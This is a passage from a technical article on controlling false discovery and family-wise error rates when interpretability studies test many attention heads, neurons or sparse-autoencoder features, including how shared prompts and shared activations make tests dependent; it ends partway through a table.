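# Valid error-rate control when tests on neural network components are statistically dependent

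## Tests on model components and the error rates they are meant to control

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by looking at its internal parts. In much of this work, researchers pick a behaviour of a language model, test the model's parts one at a time for a connection with it, and report the parts that pass. One study may run hundreds or tens of thousands of these tests, so some parts that have no connection with the behaviour will pass by chance. The same problem arises in genetics, brain imaging and drug trials, and statisticians have developed multiple-testing procedures that limit the number or share of these false reports. Some of the best-known procedures are guaranteed to do this only if the dependence between the tests meets a certain condition.

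### Heads, neurons, features and ablation

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Other papers, including *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026), also call it the hidden state. The vector starts as an embedding of the token. Every layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The model predicts the next token from the vector's final value. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use for experiments, the vector has 768 entries.

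Each layer contains attention heads and neurons. An attention head moves information between token positions. It gives a weight to every position up to and including the current one, uses those weights to combine what it reads from the residual stream at those positions, and adds a linear transformation of the result to the residual stream at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up. A neuron is a unit of the feed-forward block that follows the heads. Its activation depends on a weighted sum of the residual stream's entries at one position, and it adds a fixed vector, scaled by that activation, to the residual stream at the same position. A layer typically has four neurons for every entry of the residual stream, or 3,072 in GPT-2 small.

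Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also test the features of a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a separate network that they train on the model's activations at one place, for example the residual stream before layer 8. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, gives the usual training objective. An encoder f turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers, a decoder g turns the list back into a vector, and training minimises the average of

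‖x − g(f(x))‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second pushes most of the numbers to zero. Each number in the list is the activation of one SAE feature. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the decoder scales that direction by the feature's activation. "Component" means any head, neuron or feature that a researcher tests on its own.

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and running the model again to see how the output changes. The simplest version sets the contribution to zero. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They suggested that this was because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may rely on the component's average output as a constant. They studied indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a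 sentence with the right name. The sentence introduces two people, for example Mary and John, and breaks off at the point where John hands a drink to someone, so the correct next word is "Mary". They replaced each attention head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This method, called mean ablation, removes the part of the output that varies between sentences and keeps the part that is constant.

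### What a null hypothesis says about a component

A test needs a null hypothesis, an exact statement that nothing of interest connects the component with the behaviour. Three null hypotheses are common. In what follows, X is a component's activation on a random prompt, and Y is a label that describes either the prompt (a positive or negative film review) or the model's answer (right or wrong).

The *marginal null* is that X and Y are independent when the other components are ignored. Researchers test marginal nulls when they correlate each feature with the label. The *conditional null* is that X and Y are independent given the activations of all the other tested components. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) uses this to define an unimportant variable. The *interventional null* is that a specified intervention on the component, such as mean ablation, has no average effect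 on a specified measure of the output.

An example with two features whose activations are nearly identical shows how much these statements can differ. Suppose features A and B belong to the same SAE. On every prompt, B's activation equals A's plus independent noise with one tenth of A's standard deviation, so the two activations have a correlation of 0.995. The features' directions differ, and later layers respond to A's direction but not to B's. Let Y be the model's yes-or-no answer, and suppose the probability of a yes depends only on A's activation. A researcher reports both features.

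| Null hypothesis | Reporting A | Reporting B | False share of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | true discovery | true discovery | 0 |
| Conditional | true discovery | false discovery | 1/2 |
| Interventional (ablation) | true discovery | false discovery | 1/2 |

B predicts the answer very well, so its marginal null is false and it belongs in the report. But given A, B adds only noise, and ablating B does not change the answer. The data and the report are the same in all three rows.

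The conditional and interventional nulls also differ when B is an exact copy of A. Neither feature adds information once the other is known, so both conditional nulls are true and every feature in the report is a false discovery by that standard, although ablating A still changes the answer. Candès and colleagues describe a similar case in which any two of three variables determine the third, so all three count as unimportant. They also give an opposite example, in which Y is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads. Each coin alone is independent of Y, so both marginal nulls are true, but the two coins together determine Y.

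*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports a case close to that of A and B. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran GPT-2 small on 300 prompts of the indirect-object task and compared the activations of 24,576 SAE features between the 61 prompts on which the model failed and the 239 on which it succeeded. After correction for the number of tests, 146 features differed significantly. The strongest had an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Its automatic label is "cryptographic keys", but it responds to the words "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts containing those words and on 19 of the other 255. These results clearly reject the marginal null. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi ablated the feature on the 45 prompts, however, the number of correct answers went from three to two. This gives no support to a claim that the feature makes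 the model fail, although an ablation on 45 prompts cannot prove that it has no effect, and they point out that several features active at the same time may share the causal effect. On four other random draws of prompts, other features ranked first, as one would expect if many features carry the same signal about one word.

Attention heads show the same gap. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that heads whose attention patterns make linguistic sense are often dispensable under ablation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this kind of error, in which the quantity measured differs from the one the claim is about, separately from multiple-testing errors. The distinction matters because a correction for the number of tests controls only false rejections of the null hypothesis that the researcher tested. Correcting marginal p-values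 therefore does not control the rate of false causal claims.

The interventional null needs more specification than the other two. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component's output with the constant that damages the model least. The measured effect is then never larger than under zero or mean ablation, and a head that has an effect under zero ablation may have none under optimal ablation. The output measure also matters, because ablation cannot lower an accuracy of zero but can still lower the log-probability of the correct answer. GPT-2 small answered none of the arithmetic questions correctly in Huang's (2026) study of head ablation, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*

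The hypothesis being tested also depends on where in the code a head is removed. GPT-2 mixes the outputs of a layer's heads through a matrix before adding them to the residual stream. Huang found an existing program that set a slice of numbers to zero after this mixing, which removes part of every head's output. Across all heads, the effects from this program had a correlation of 0.057 with the effects of properly removing one head, and the two top-five lists had no head in common. A p-value from the faulty program could be valid, but for a different hypothesis than the intended one.

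A true interventional null also does not imply that the head does nothing. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that copy the right name to the output only when the heads that usually do so are missing, so ablating a backup head alone may change little. The null also concerns an average, so it is true of a head that helps on half of the prompts and harms equally on the rest.

### From one p-value to an error rate for the whole study

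One can test an interventional null by recording, for each of n prompts, how much the log-probability of the correct answer drops when head j is removed. Huang averaged this drop for each head of GPT-2 small. If the true average is zero and the prompts are independent, the observed average divided by its standard error approximately follows a standard normal distribution when n is large. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Multiple-testing procedures need p-values to satisfy P(p ≤ t) ≤ t for every t between 0 and 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Ruodu Wang (2022) takes this property as the definition of a p-value in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*.

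A researcher who accepts every p-value up to 0.05 therefore has a chance of up to one in twenty of reporting any given component that has no effect. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. If none of them had any effect, about 7 would pass on average. The same calculation gives about 1,229 for the 24,576 features that Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested, and about 1,638 for the 32,768 features of the SAE that Enkhbayar took from one layer of Pythia-70M, a smaller model than GPT-2 small. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates such false positives on a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. Several correlations between its activations and the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences had p-values below 0.05.

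Researchers can reduce the number of tests beforehand. *ObserverBench* (2026) describes ranking 784 heads by their attention to the relevant word, then ablating only the top 32 on a separate set of prompts. A correction then has to count only 32 tests. The separate prompts are essential. Liga and colleagues, who located attention heads in 14 models and SAE features in seven of them, report that components look more specific than they are when a study tests them on the same examples it used to select them. Correcting for 32 tests does not remove this bias.

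Classical multiple-testing procedures, in use since the early 1950s, limit the probability of making any false report. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed instead limiting the expected share of reports that are false. Suppose a study tests m null hypotheses, of which m₀ are true. It rejects R of them and so reports R components. Of these R rejections, an unknown number V are of true nulls.

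- The family-wise error rate (FWER) is P(V ≥ 1), the probability of at least one false report.
- The false discovery proportion (FDP) is V / max(R, 1), the false share of the report in this one study. It counts as 0 when the report is empty.
- The false discovery rate (FDR) is E[V / max(R, 1)], the average of the FDP over repetitions of the study.

The FDP is at most 1, and it is 0 when V = 0. Its average, the FDR, is therefore at most the probability that V ≥ 1, which is the FWER, so any procedure that keeps the FWER below 5% also keeps the FDR below 5%. When all nulls are true, every rejection is false, so the FDP is 1 whenever anything is rejected and the two rates are equal. Because the FDR is an average, controlling it does not limit the proportion of false rejections in a single study. For example, if 95 out of 100 repetitions had no false rejections and the other five had only false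 rejections, the FDR would be 0.05.

The choice of error rate depends on how the results will be used. One use Benjamini and Hochberg had in mind for the FDR was screening, where follow-up work is planned and a few false leads do little harm. Moghadasi and Ghaderi controlled the FWER because a person would then interpret each feature that passed the test.

### Benjamini–Hochberg, Bonferroni and Holm on ten heads

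The table below lists, in increasing order, the p-values from an invented study that ablates ten heads one at a time. The target level α is 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with α/m, here 0.005. The probability that at least one true null has a p-value below this threshold is at most the sum of the m₀ separate probabilities, which is at most m₀α/m. This bound holds under any dependence between the tests.

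Holm's procedure, from 1979, goes through the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th smallest with α/(m + 1 − k). It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and rejects only the hypotheses before that point. It also controls the FWER under any dependence. When Holm first rejects a true null, the m + 1 − k hypotheses not yet rejected include all m₀ true nulls, so the threshold is at most α/m₀. A false rejection therefore requires at least one true null to have a p-value of at most α/m₀, and adding the probabilities of this over the m₀ true nulls gives at most α.

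The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) aims at the FDR and works as follows.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the k-th smallest the threshold kα/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Reject the hypotheses with the k smallest p-values, or none if no p-value meets its threshold.

| Head | p-value | BH threshold | Holm threshold | BH | Holm |
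|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | reject | reject |
| 2 | 0.0040 | 0.010 | 0.0056 | reject | reject |
| 3 | 0.0110 | 0.015 | 0.0063 | reject | – |
| 4 | 0.0170 | 0.020 | 0.0071 | reject | – |
| 5 | 0.0240 | 0.025 | 0.0083 | reject | – |
| 6 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.0100 | – | – |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.035 | 0.0125 | – | – |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.040 | 0.0167 | – | – |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.045 | 0.0250 | – | – |
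| 10 | 0.87 | 0.050 | 0.0500 | – | – |

BH rejects five hypotheses, while Bonferroni and Holm each reject only those for heads 1 and 2. This difference can change a study's conclusions. In Benjamini and Hochberg's example, a trial of two heart-attack treatments with 15 comparisons, Bonferroni rejected three null hypotheses. BH rejected the same three and a fourth, which concerned mortality.

Whether BH rejects one head depends on the p-values of the others. If head 3 had a p-value of 0.016, above its threshold of 0.015, BH would still reject it because head 5's p-value is below 0.025. If head 4 had a p-value of 0.022 and head 5 had 0.026, BH would reject neither, though it would reject head 4 at 0.022 if head 5 kept its current p-value. Bonferroni uses a threshold of 0.005 for every head, regardless of the other heads' p-values.

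Dependence also matters for single-test thresholds, but its effect there is easy to bound. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024), a page of online notes, works through an example with ten true nulls, each tested at a cut-off of 0.05. The chance of at least one false report is 5% if all ten tests are copies of one another, about 40% if they are independent, and 50% if no two can give false reports together. The Bonferroni correction sets its cut-off for the last case. This cut-off is only slightly stricter than necessary when the tests are independent (0.005 instead of the exact 0.0051), but much stricter than necessary when they are strongly positively correlated.

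For BH the argument is more delicate. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that it keeps the FDR at or below α when the test statistics are independent, and Ruodu Wang gives a short proof in which one can see what independence does. A true null j that BH rejects contributes 1/R to the FDP. Therefore

FDR = Σⱼ Σᵣ (1/r) · P(pⱼ ≤ αr/m and R = r),

where j runs over the true nulls and r from 1 to m. Now let Rⱼ be the number of rejections that BH would make if pⱼ were 0. This number depends only on the other p-values. Whenever BH rejects j, Rⱼ equals R, because lowering a p-value that is already below the cut-off changes nothing, and so Rⱼ can take the place of R in the formula. If pⱼ is independent of the other p-values, the probability splits into a product, P(pⱼ ≤ αr/m) · P(Rⱼ = r), and this is at most (αr/m) · P(Rⱼ = r). The r cancels against 1/r, the probabilities of the possible values of Rⱼ add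 up to 1, and each true null contributes at most α/m. The result is FDR ≤ αm₀/m. If six of the ten heads had no effect and the tests were independent, the FDR would be at most 0.03.

The proof uses independence only once, to split the probability into a product. Without independence, a head that has no effect may tend to get a small p-value in the same repetitions in which BH sets a high cut-off, and the bound can fail. Later work showed that the bound still holds under a certain kind of positive dependence, and that a stricter version, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, is valid under any dependence, though it rejects only one of the ten hypotheses above. The heads of one model all read from and write to the same residual stream, and researchers usually test them on the same prompts. How much of the BH guarantee still holds when the tests are correlated in this way?

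## How shared activations and shared prompts make tests dependent

The data in such a study form a table with one row for each observation and one column for each component. Each entry is the component's activation on that observation, or the change in the model's output when the component is removed. Researchers compute one p-value from each column, then correct the whole set for multiple testing. Rows can depend on one another, and so can columns, with different consequences.

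Rows are dependent when, for example, they are tokens from the same prompt or prompts written from the same template. Ordinary tests assume independent rows, so this dependence makes their p-values wrong, and usually too small. Multiple-testing corrections cannot fix this, because they all assume valid p-values. If the rows are independent, dependence between columns leaves each p-value valid and matters only for corrections such as BH, whose guarantee depends on how the tests are related.

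### Many tokens from few prompts

Suppose a researcher records the activations of 24,576 SAE features on 100 prompts of 50 tokens each. Half of the prompts are positive reviews and half are negative. For each feature, the researcher compares the 2,500 activations from positive reviews with the 2,500 from negative ones, treating all 5,000 as independent observations.

Take a feature that has no connection with the label. Let its activation have variance σ², and let any two tokens of the same prompt have correlation ρ. The feature's average over the m tokens of a prompt then has variance

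(σ²/m) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

because the sum contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². The researcher's test uses σ²/m and leaves out the second factor, which survey statisticians call the design effect. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.1 it is 5.9, so the 5,000 tokens are worth about 847 independent ones. The test statistic should have a standard deviation of 1 but has one of √5.9, or about 2.43. It passes the usual cut-off of 1.96 in 42% of repetitions instead of 5%.

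The table below gives the same calculation for other values of ρ. The last column is for the case where none of the 24,576 features is related to the label and the researcher applies the Bonferroni correction at 0.05.

| Within-prompt correlation ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent tokens | True false-positive rate at a nominal 5% | Expected false reports after Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
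| 0 | 1 | 5,000 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 3,356 | 11% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 847 | 42% | about 1,240 |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 196 | 70% | about 8,500 |

At ρ = 0.1, even Bonferroni correction falsely flags about 5% of the unrelated features, roughly the rate expected from an uncorrected threshold if the p-values were valid.

The design effect is this large because all tokens in a prompt share one label. If the label instead varies from token to token, with within-prompt correlation ρ_Y, the design effect becomes 1 + (m − 1)ρρ_Y. A label such as "this token is a digit" may have a low ρ_Y in ordinary prose and so cause little inflation.

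Real activations are correlated within a text. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured the average similarity between a layer's activations at two token positions in five language models, on a scale where unrelated positions score 0 and identical activations score 1. The similarity grew with depth. At long distances it levelled off above zero, because each text has its own average activation. Some of the similarity also came from SAE features that stay active over runs of consecutive tokens. Removing one long-running feature lowered the similarity within its run by 3 to 13 percent, depending on the model and the text, while removing a briefly active feature lowered it by at most 0.7 percent.

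Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that the preceding 500 tokens account for up to 80% of the variance of a token's activation. Part of that figure is due to geometry, since any 500 vectors span a sizeable part of the activation space. They also proved that the usual SAE training objective amounts to assuming that features at different positions are independent, so researchers cannot count on the SAE to remove the correlation.

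Keeping only every tenth token does not make the remaining tokens independent, because the part of their similarity that comes from the text's average does not fade with distance. Token-level tests also distort the ranking of features, because ρ differs between features. Among features unrelated to a prompt-level label, those that stay active for a paragraph tend to get larger test statistics than those that respond to single words. The simple remedy is to average each feature over the tokens of each prompt and compare the 50 averages from one group with the 50 from the other.

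### Choosing the sampling unit

Averaging over tokens is enough only if the prompts are independent. Researchers often write a few templates and fill them with different names, places or objects, and prompts from the same template share wording, length and difficulty. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the design effect to such families of prompts. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the design effect is 3.4, so 100 prompts give about as much information as 29 independent ones.

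*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models flatter or agree with users, used 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, which gives a design effect of 5.15 and an effective sample of about 1,716. The original confidence intervals were therefore about 2.3 times too narrow. This correlation is between scores of the models' answers, and the correlation between activations may differ.

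Some evidence suggests that prompts from the same template also rely on the same internal components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) cites a study that traced a separate circuit, or subnetwork, for each prompt of the indirect-object task. The circuits fell into recurring families, which Makou and colleagues take as a sign of systematic differences between templates. If they are right, a head's ablation effect will tend to be similar on two prompts from the same template, and 100 prompts from ten templates may provide little more information about that head than one prompt from each.

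The right sampling unit also depends on the claim. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a result from econometrics that the need to cluster depends on how a study draws its data, and that correlation within groups is not enough to decide it. If a researcher fixes ten templates, draws each prompt independently from them, and makes a claim only about prompts from those ten, the prompts are the sampling units. If the claim is about indirect-object sentences in general, the ten templates are a sample, and the templates are the units. A p-value that treats prompts as the units can then be far too small, even if it is valid for the claim about the ten templates.

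Samples become small when templates are the units. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as a common minimum for clustered standard errors, and puts the actual false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8 to 12% for studies with 11 to 20 clusters. Correcting for thousands of tests worsens the problem, because the p-values must then be accurate far into the tail of the distribution.

Some recent interpretability papers explicitly choose their unit of analysis. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the answers generated from it. It computes every statistic within these groups first, because the items in a group share difficulty and topic. This reduced 195 rows to 75 groups in one set of prompts, although one analysis still used the rows. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li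 and Chen (2026) divided their prompts by task, answer and length, because comparing across all the prompts would mostly contrast different answers and lengths. Their inference treats the resulting groups as independent, and they leave clustering by template to later work.

### How test statistics inherit correlations

From here on, the rows are independent prompts and every p-value is valid. The remaining question is how the test statistics of two components vary together over repetitions of the study.

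Begin with tests of the marginal null, in which a researcher correlates each feature with a label. Scale the activations Xⱼ and the label Y to have mean 0 and variance 1. With n prompts, the test statistic for feature j is approximately

Zⱼ = (1/√n) · Σᵢ XᵢⱼYᵢ,

which has mean 0 and variance 1 if the feature is unrelated to the label. For two features j and k, products from different prompts contribute nothing to the covariance, because the prompts are independent. If the label is independent of both features together, this leaves

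Cov(Zⱼ, Zₖ) = E[XⱼY · XₖY] = E[Y²] · E[XⱼXₖ] = rⱼₖ,

where rⱼₖ is the correlation between the two features' activations. The null statistics correlate exactly as the features do. Features A and B in the earlier example had a correlation of 0.995. If neither had any connection with some other label, their test statistics would also have a correlation of 0.995, and a study that falsely reported one would nearly always report the other. Researchers can compute these correlations from the activations alone, before they look at the labels.

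Ablation tests have no label and instead use Dᵢⱼ, the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer on prompt i when component j is removed. The test statistic is Tⱼ = √n · D̄ⱼ/sⱼ, where D̄ⱼ is the average drop across the n prompts and sⱼ is its standard deviation across prompts. When n is large, sⱼ is nearly constant over repetitions of the experiment, so the correlation between Tⱼ and Tₖ is approximately the correlation between Dᵢⱼ and Dᵢₖ across prompts. For two attention heads, this correlation depends on whether they are especially useful on the same prompts. Two heads could have unrelated activations and highly correlated ablation effects, or the reverse.

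### A one-factor model of ablation effects

Prompts differ in difficulty, and difficulty can change the effect of many components at once. The simplest model of this is

Dᵢⱼ = μⱼ + bⱼfᵢ + εᵢⱼ.

Here μⱼ is the average effect of removing component j, and the interventional null is μⱼ = 0. The difficulty fᵢ of prompt i has mean 0 and variance 1 and is the same for every component. The weight bⱼ, which can be positive or negative, is how strongly component j's effect changes with difficulty. The noise εᵢⱼ has variance σⱼ² and is independent across prompts and components.

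Averaging over the n prompts and dividing by the standard error gives, for large n,

Tⱼ = √n · μⱼ/sⱼ + aⱼF + √(1 − aⱼ²) · Eⱼ, with aⱼ = bⱼ/√(bⱼ² + σⱼ²).

F is √n times the average difficulty of the prompts in the study and is approximately standard normal. The Eⱼ are independent standard normal variables. This is a one-factor model, in which every component's test statistic includes F, multiplied by its own signed weight aⱼ. The correlation between two statistics is aⱼaₖ, which is positive if the weights have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs.

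A component that helps on hard prompts and does equal harm on easy ones satisfies the null hypothesis but has a positive weight. If the study happens to draw more hard prompts than usual, this component and every other null component with a positive weight will look helpful.

Suppose 100 heads satisfy the null hypothesis, half with weights of 0.6 and half with weights of −0.6. A researcher tests whether removing each head lowers the log-probability, using the 5% level without a correction. Over many repetitions, an average of five heads pass. The average is about two when F = 0 and about 14 when F = 2, nearly all of them from the half with positive weights. With two-sided tests, which count effects in either direction, the averages are about 1 and 17, and both halves contribute equally. Every p-value is valid, but the false reports are concentrated in some repetitions. This matters for BH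 because its cut-off depends on the number of small p-values.

The closest evidence for signed weights of this kind comes from Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They asked four language models whether factual statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carry 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They then moved the core's activation in steps from its value on a true statement to its value on the matching false one, or the other way round. At each step, or dose, they measured how much later neurons and other directions contributed to the verdict. The contributions approximately followed

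contribution = own effect + slope × dose.

Of the 81 later directions that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these slopes, 52 were negative, meaning the direction opposed the core, and 16 were positive. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

This has the same form as the one-factor model, with the core's signal in place of prompt difficulty. But Ahmad and colleagues set the dose themselves and averaged over prompts. In ordinary use, the core's signal probably varies from prompt to prompt. If so, the same slopes should produce correlated effects across prompts, but they did not measure those correlations. They also chose directions linked to words such as "true" and "false", so the ratio of 52 to 16 need not hold for a model as a whole. A real study may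 need several factors, such as one for topic and one for sentence length.

### Why components' tests correlate positively

All features of an SAE are functions of the same activation vector, which is enough to force some correlation between them. Before an SAE sets most features to zero, each feature is a weighted sum of the vector's entries. In GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features and 768 entries, the root-mean-square correlation between these sums must be at least about 0.036, although individual correlations can have either sign. Setting small values to zero can greatly lower this figure, so it does not show how correlated the final activations are.

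Stronger correlations arise when several features represent one concept. In *feature splitting*, a concept that one feature could represent is spread over several narrower ones. In *feature absorption*, a general feature fails to fire where a more specific one has taken over. For example, a feature for words beginning with "s" might not fire on "short" because a feature for that word already carries the information. Guo and colleagues note that both processes can leave a concept spread over features with dependent scores. In their extreme case, two activations are identical but the model uses only the second. A regression on the first predicts that changing it will change the output one for one, but changing it actually has no effect.

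In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) describes an ordinary SAE with one feature for the word "too" and a differently trained SAE in which that feature was split into two, one for "too hot" and one for "me too". Split features like these rarely fire on the same token, so their correlation is slightly negative when the rows are tokens. The correlation can become positive when the rows are whole prompts. Features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" would never fire on the same word, but texts that mention one day often mention the other. The sampling unit therefore affects the dependence between tests as well as the validity of each p-value.

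*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) modeled which features are active together after controlling for all the others. Within a fixed group of features that jointly represented a concept, the direct links were mostly positive, but some were inhibitory. The angle between two features' directions is a poor substitute for such measurements. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) notes that an SAE can contain closely aligned features as long as they do not fire on the same input.

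Attention heads can also duplicate one another. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images that conflict with general knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads together changed some of the answers, but 85.5% of those answers did not change when any one of the heads was removed alone. Single removals still shifted the balance between the image-based and knowledge-based answers, so each head contributed partially. If these contributions rise and fall with the same signal in the prompt, the heads' ablation effects will correlate positively. Redundancy was much lower in PaliGemma 3B, where one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Redundancy can also vary within a model. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) found that heads in the middle layers are more distinct from one another than those in early and late layers.

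Redundancy also makes effects small. In the "hydra effect", other pathways compensate for an ablated component. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* discusses this as a case where several causes are each sufficient for the same behaviour. If either of two heads is enough on every prompt, removing only one changes nothing, so the interventional null is true for each head even though the behaviour needs at least one of them.

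Ablation effects can also be positively correlated because researchers compute them all by subtracting from the result of the same unmodified run. If the output measure is random, for example because the model samples its answers, the noise in that run enters every effect. When all the runs are equally noisy and their noise is independent, the noise in any two effects has a correlation of 0.5. Measuring exact log-probabilities avoids this source of correlation.

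### Why some tests correlate negatively

Some attention heads suppress the correct answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models four labelled examples of a rule and a fifth case to label. Across six settings (three models and two families of rules), Wang identified 54 cases of a head that supported the correct label ("writers") and 27 of a head that suppressed it ("cancellers"). Removing the cancellers raised accuracy in every setting, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one setting, removing the writers lowered the log-probability of the correct label relative to the wrong one by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged.

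Two components can have opposite average effects without their tests being negatively correlated. In the one-factor model, the averages are the μⱼ, while the correlation depends on the weights bⱼ. The correlation is negative only if the cancellers suppress the answer more on the prompts where the writers support it more. There is indirect evidence that they might, since in 20 of the 27 cases the suppression came mainly from the content of the examples and the question rather than from punctuation or the start-of-text token. Han-yu Wang also found that a group of heads that cancelled on one rule task supported correct answers when the task was to give antonyms. The signs of the weights can therefore change with the task, so a researcher cannot measure them once for a model and reuse them for other tasks.

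The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small suggest a similar pattern. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads of the indirect-object circuit and found that seven followed their straight-line rule, all with negative slopes. On their account, such heads oppose the main signal all the time, and an ablation removes the signal they were opposing rather than switching them on. If the main signal is stronger on some prompts than on others, the effect of removing its source will be negatively correlated with the effect of removing an opposing head, and the effects of removing two opposing heads will be positively correlated.

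Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain backup heads through interaction. The residual stream carries information around every component, so the effect of replacing one head's output depends on what the rest of the model is doing. They split the usual effect into a part that passes through the head alone and an interaction term. That term depends on how much the head's output changes, how much everything that bypasses it changes, and how curved the later computation is between the two. For backup heads the interaction is negative and hides their importance. Its sign varies with a head's role. It was negative for a head that copies the name to the output and positive for one that steers the copying heads away from the repeated name. Much of what bypasses one head also bypasses the others, so the interaction adds a shared component to their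 effects, with a sign that differs between heads.

The same paper shows that summing the effects of removing single heads poorly predicts the effect of removing them together. Removing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the score difference between the right and wrong names by 3.68, less than removing only the 26 heads of the known circuit. With the circuit removed, some of the other heads must have been lowering that difference further.

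Normalisation can also produce negative dependence. A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each block and before the final prediction, so a component that writes a large vector on some prompt reduces every other component's share of the stream, and deleting it increases those shares again. Earlier work attributed part of the compensation after ablation to this rescaling. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked. However, they replaced an activation with its value on the opposite statement, which need not shrink the stream as deletion does, so the figure may be larger for zero ablation.

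SAE features compete because training limits how many can be active at once. In Levinson's SAE, an average of 64 of the 20,480 features fire on each token. This competition can produce only very weak negative correlations. Two features that each fire on a share p of tokens and never fire together have a correlation of −p/(1 − p), which is about −0.003 when p is 64/20,480.

Similarly, the average correlation among m test statistics of equal variance cannot be below −1/(m − 1), or −0.007 for 144 heads, because the variance of their sum cannot be negative. Two groups of statistics can have strong negative correlations with each other, but the statistics within each group must then correlate positively.

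### Measured correlations

Levinson made the most extensive measurement for SAE features, computing correlations between the firing of about 209 million pairs of features on layer 20 of GPT-2 large. The average absolute correlation was about 0.0023 for an ordinary SAE and 7.5% lower for one trained to discourage overlap between features. These averages do not show how many of the correlations are negative. Levinson argues that most of these small correlations come from features whose directions partly mix the same parts of the activation space. By the derivation above, token-level tests of these features against an unrelated label would be nearly uncorrelated for most pairs if the tokens were independent.

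Those figures come from general web text and record only whether a feature fires on a token. A study of one task uses a much narrower set of prompts, averages activations over tokens or takes only the last token's, and often keeps only the features that are active on those prompts. Correlations can then be far stronger. The 146 features that Moghadasi and Ghaderi reported may be an example.

Few measurements exist for heads. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) cites earlier work on a four-layer transformer that found a strong correlation of −0.70 between components that write information and components that erase it. That work also found one head whose output later components removed almost entirely. The correlation comes from one small model, however, and does not concern ablation effects across prompts. The studies by Ahmad, Han-yu Wang and Vaidyanathan and their colleagues show that effects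 of both signs exist, which is weaker evidence than a correlation matrix would provide.

Any ablation study that records each component's effect on each prompt can compute the correlation matrix of those effects across prompts. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and with 100 independent prompts each correlation has a standard error of about 0.1. That is precise enough to detect a strong common factor easily, but not to establish that all 10,296 true correlations are nonnegative.

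## When positive dependence keeps Benjamini–Hochberg valid

BH remains valid under some kinds of correlation. If we test ten heads at α = 0.05, BH's possible cut-offs are 0.005, 0.010 and so on up to 0.050. Suppose one of these heads has no effect and its p-value is uniform between 0 and 1. When BH rejects this head, it adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, where R is the total number of heads rejected, so a false rejection adds less when BH rejects more heads. The table gives the head's average contribution to the FDR in three invented cases.

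| Number of rejections R (counting this head if BH rejects it) | Contribution to the FDR |
|---|---|
| Four other heads always have tiny p-values, so the cut-off for this head is always 0.025 | 0.025/5 = 0.005 |
| R is 5 when the head's p-value is at most 0.01, and 2 otherwise | 0.01/5 = 0.002 |
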